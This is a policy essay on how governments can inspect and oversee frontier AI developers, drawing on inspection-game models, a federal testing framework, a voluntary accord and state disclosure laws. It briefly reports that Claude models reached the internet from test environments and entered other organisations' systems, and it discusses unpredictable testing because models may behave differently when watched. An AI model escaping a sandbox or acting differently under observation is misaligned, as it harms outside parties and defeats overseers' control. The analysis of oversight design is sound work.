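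The government finished the detailed framework by early August but has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether they had taken part. OpenAI did say it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense for the reason Lazear gives. A developer that knew them could train its model to pass without making it safer in other ways. Keeping the standard and the results secret is harder to justify. In the model by Varas and colleagues, the firm maintains its quality because inspections affect its reputation. An AI developer that skips the review or does badly loses no customers if nobody finds out. The government could publish the standard, a list of participants and a short verdict on each model without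 revealing any questions.

A review at each release is a predictable inspection. It suits a government that mainly wants information about a new model, but it is less useful for checking how a company behaves between releases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. A review that starts 30 days before partners get the model may come too late to prevent such incidents.

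The voluntary AI accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29 covers training as well as release. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. On December 3, they agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and clean reports from different companies may not be comparable.

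State laws are binding but mostly concern disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days, so under a 15-day deadline, a developer could have an incident on the first day of such a preview and release the model to everyone before it had to report the incident.

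New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than the smallest company the law covers earns in a day. The fine alone won't deter a developer that expects to gain a week on its rivals, but bad publicity or losing a government contract might. With such small fines and few inspectors, the speeding example favours announcing a few narrow priorities, such as tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and checking those thoroughly. Random checks spread thinly across everything would need much larger penalties to work.

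Incident reports can help a small staff by directing inspectors to where something has already gone wrong. But a developer may not report incidents if doing so mainly brings more inspections. In the model in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the best arrangement has regular inspections that stop while a firm admits to being out of compliance, because the overseer gains little by inspecting a firm that has already confessed. An AI regulator could likewise suspend routine checks of a problem while a developer that reported it promptly makes repairs, and investigate more closely when a customer or employee reports the incident first.

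### Drivers, developers and models

A campaign that deters two thirds of drunk drivers is a success, because there are many of them and each can do limited harm. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a single failure could be severe, so an overseer can't rely on averages in the same way. Concentrating on one company until it complies is a particular problem, because the others go largely unwatched in the meantime. If a regulator suspends one developer's model, its rivals also gain customers, including rivals that are no more careful.

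An inspector that depends on the consent or fees of the company it inspects can't credibly commit to the random visits in von Stengel's model. Unlike police, who can stop a car without permission, the American government can test an AI model before release only if the developer agrees. Under the accord, companies also hire their own auditors.

An overseer should expect developers to move risky work to wherever nobody is checking, just as Rajasthan's drivers tried the third road. For example, if the government examines only models that are about to be released, a company can use a stronger model internally for months before anyone outside tests it.

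Deterrence may not apply when the inspectee is an AI model. Fines don't affect a model, and developers don't know whether the prospect of retraining would. Testing a model therefore serves mainly to inform the overseer rather than to deter the model. The tests should still be hard to predict, so that they show how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

Models are easier to inspect than drivers in some ways. A tester can put the same model through a situation thousands of times with small changes, and the results apply to every identical copy.

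Computer records also allow an inspector to look back. In Dresher's game, the inspectee gains by waiting until the inspection has passed and then violating. Suppose the inspector could wait until both periods were over and then pick one at random to examine. A violation in either period would have an even chance of discovery, so the inspector would average 0 instead of −1/3. Looking back removes the inspectee's advantage from waiting, though it can't undo the harm. It works only if the records are complete, the company can't alter them, and they still exist when the auditor arrives. An auditor who came once a year and relied on the customer data that Anthropic keeps for 30 days would see only the last month.

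### What to build before it is needed

Waiting for evidence has option value only if the overseer can still act in time once the evidence arrives. Suppose a team of expert testers takes a year to recruit and train, and building it a year early uses 2 units. If a dangerous model arrives before the team is ready, the loss is 40 units. The government should start now if it sees more than a 5% chance of such a model arriving within the year. If it could assemble the team in a week, it would lose almost nothing by waiting for a warning.

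Governments should start early on getting security clearances for testers, building safe facilities for handling unreleased models and putting staff in place to receive incident reports, because all of these take a long time. Record-keeping is even more urgent, since nobody can later recreate records that a company never kept. Developers also need to prepare, for instance by building a way to identify users, which Anthropic lacked in June.

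Testing capacity also has to cover busy periods. Suppose developers submit 12 models a year at random times and each review takes 30 days. On average, about one model would be under review, but two or more would overlap about a quarter of the time, and three or more 8% of the time. Real releases probably cluster more because rivals respond to each other. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra came out two days apart in September. A government that can't afford a permanent team large enough for the busiest weeks could sign agreements in advance with outside testers.

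Officials can wait for evidence before settling the test questions, the capability thresholds and the length of the review window. They can usually change the questions and thresholds within weeks, and detailed rules written too early may fit the wrong models. If testers recorded the day they found each serious problem, the government would soon know whether a 14-day review catches nearly all of them or whether important ones are still appearing on day 30. Those records would be a better basis for choosing between 14, 30 and 90 days than the bargaining that settled the length in June.

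Outside audits require building capacity early and gathering evidence later. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This gives auditors time to learn the work, and the voluntary audits starting under the federal accord could serve as a pilot. Illinois will learn little from them if each auditor uses a different method and reports only to the company's board. The companies could avoid this by agreeing on a shared core of tests before the first audits and publishing afterward which methods found problems.
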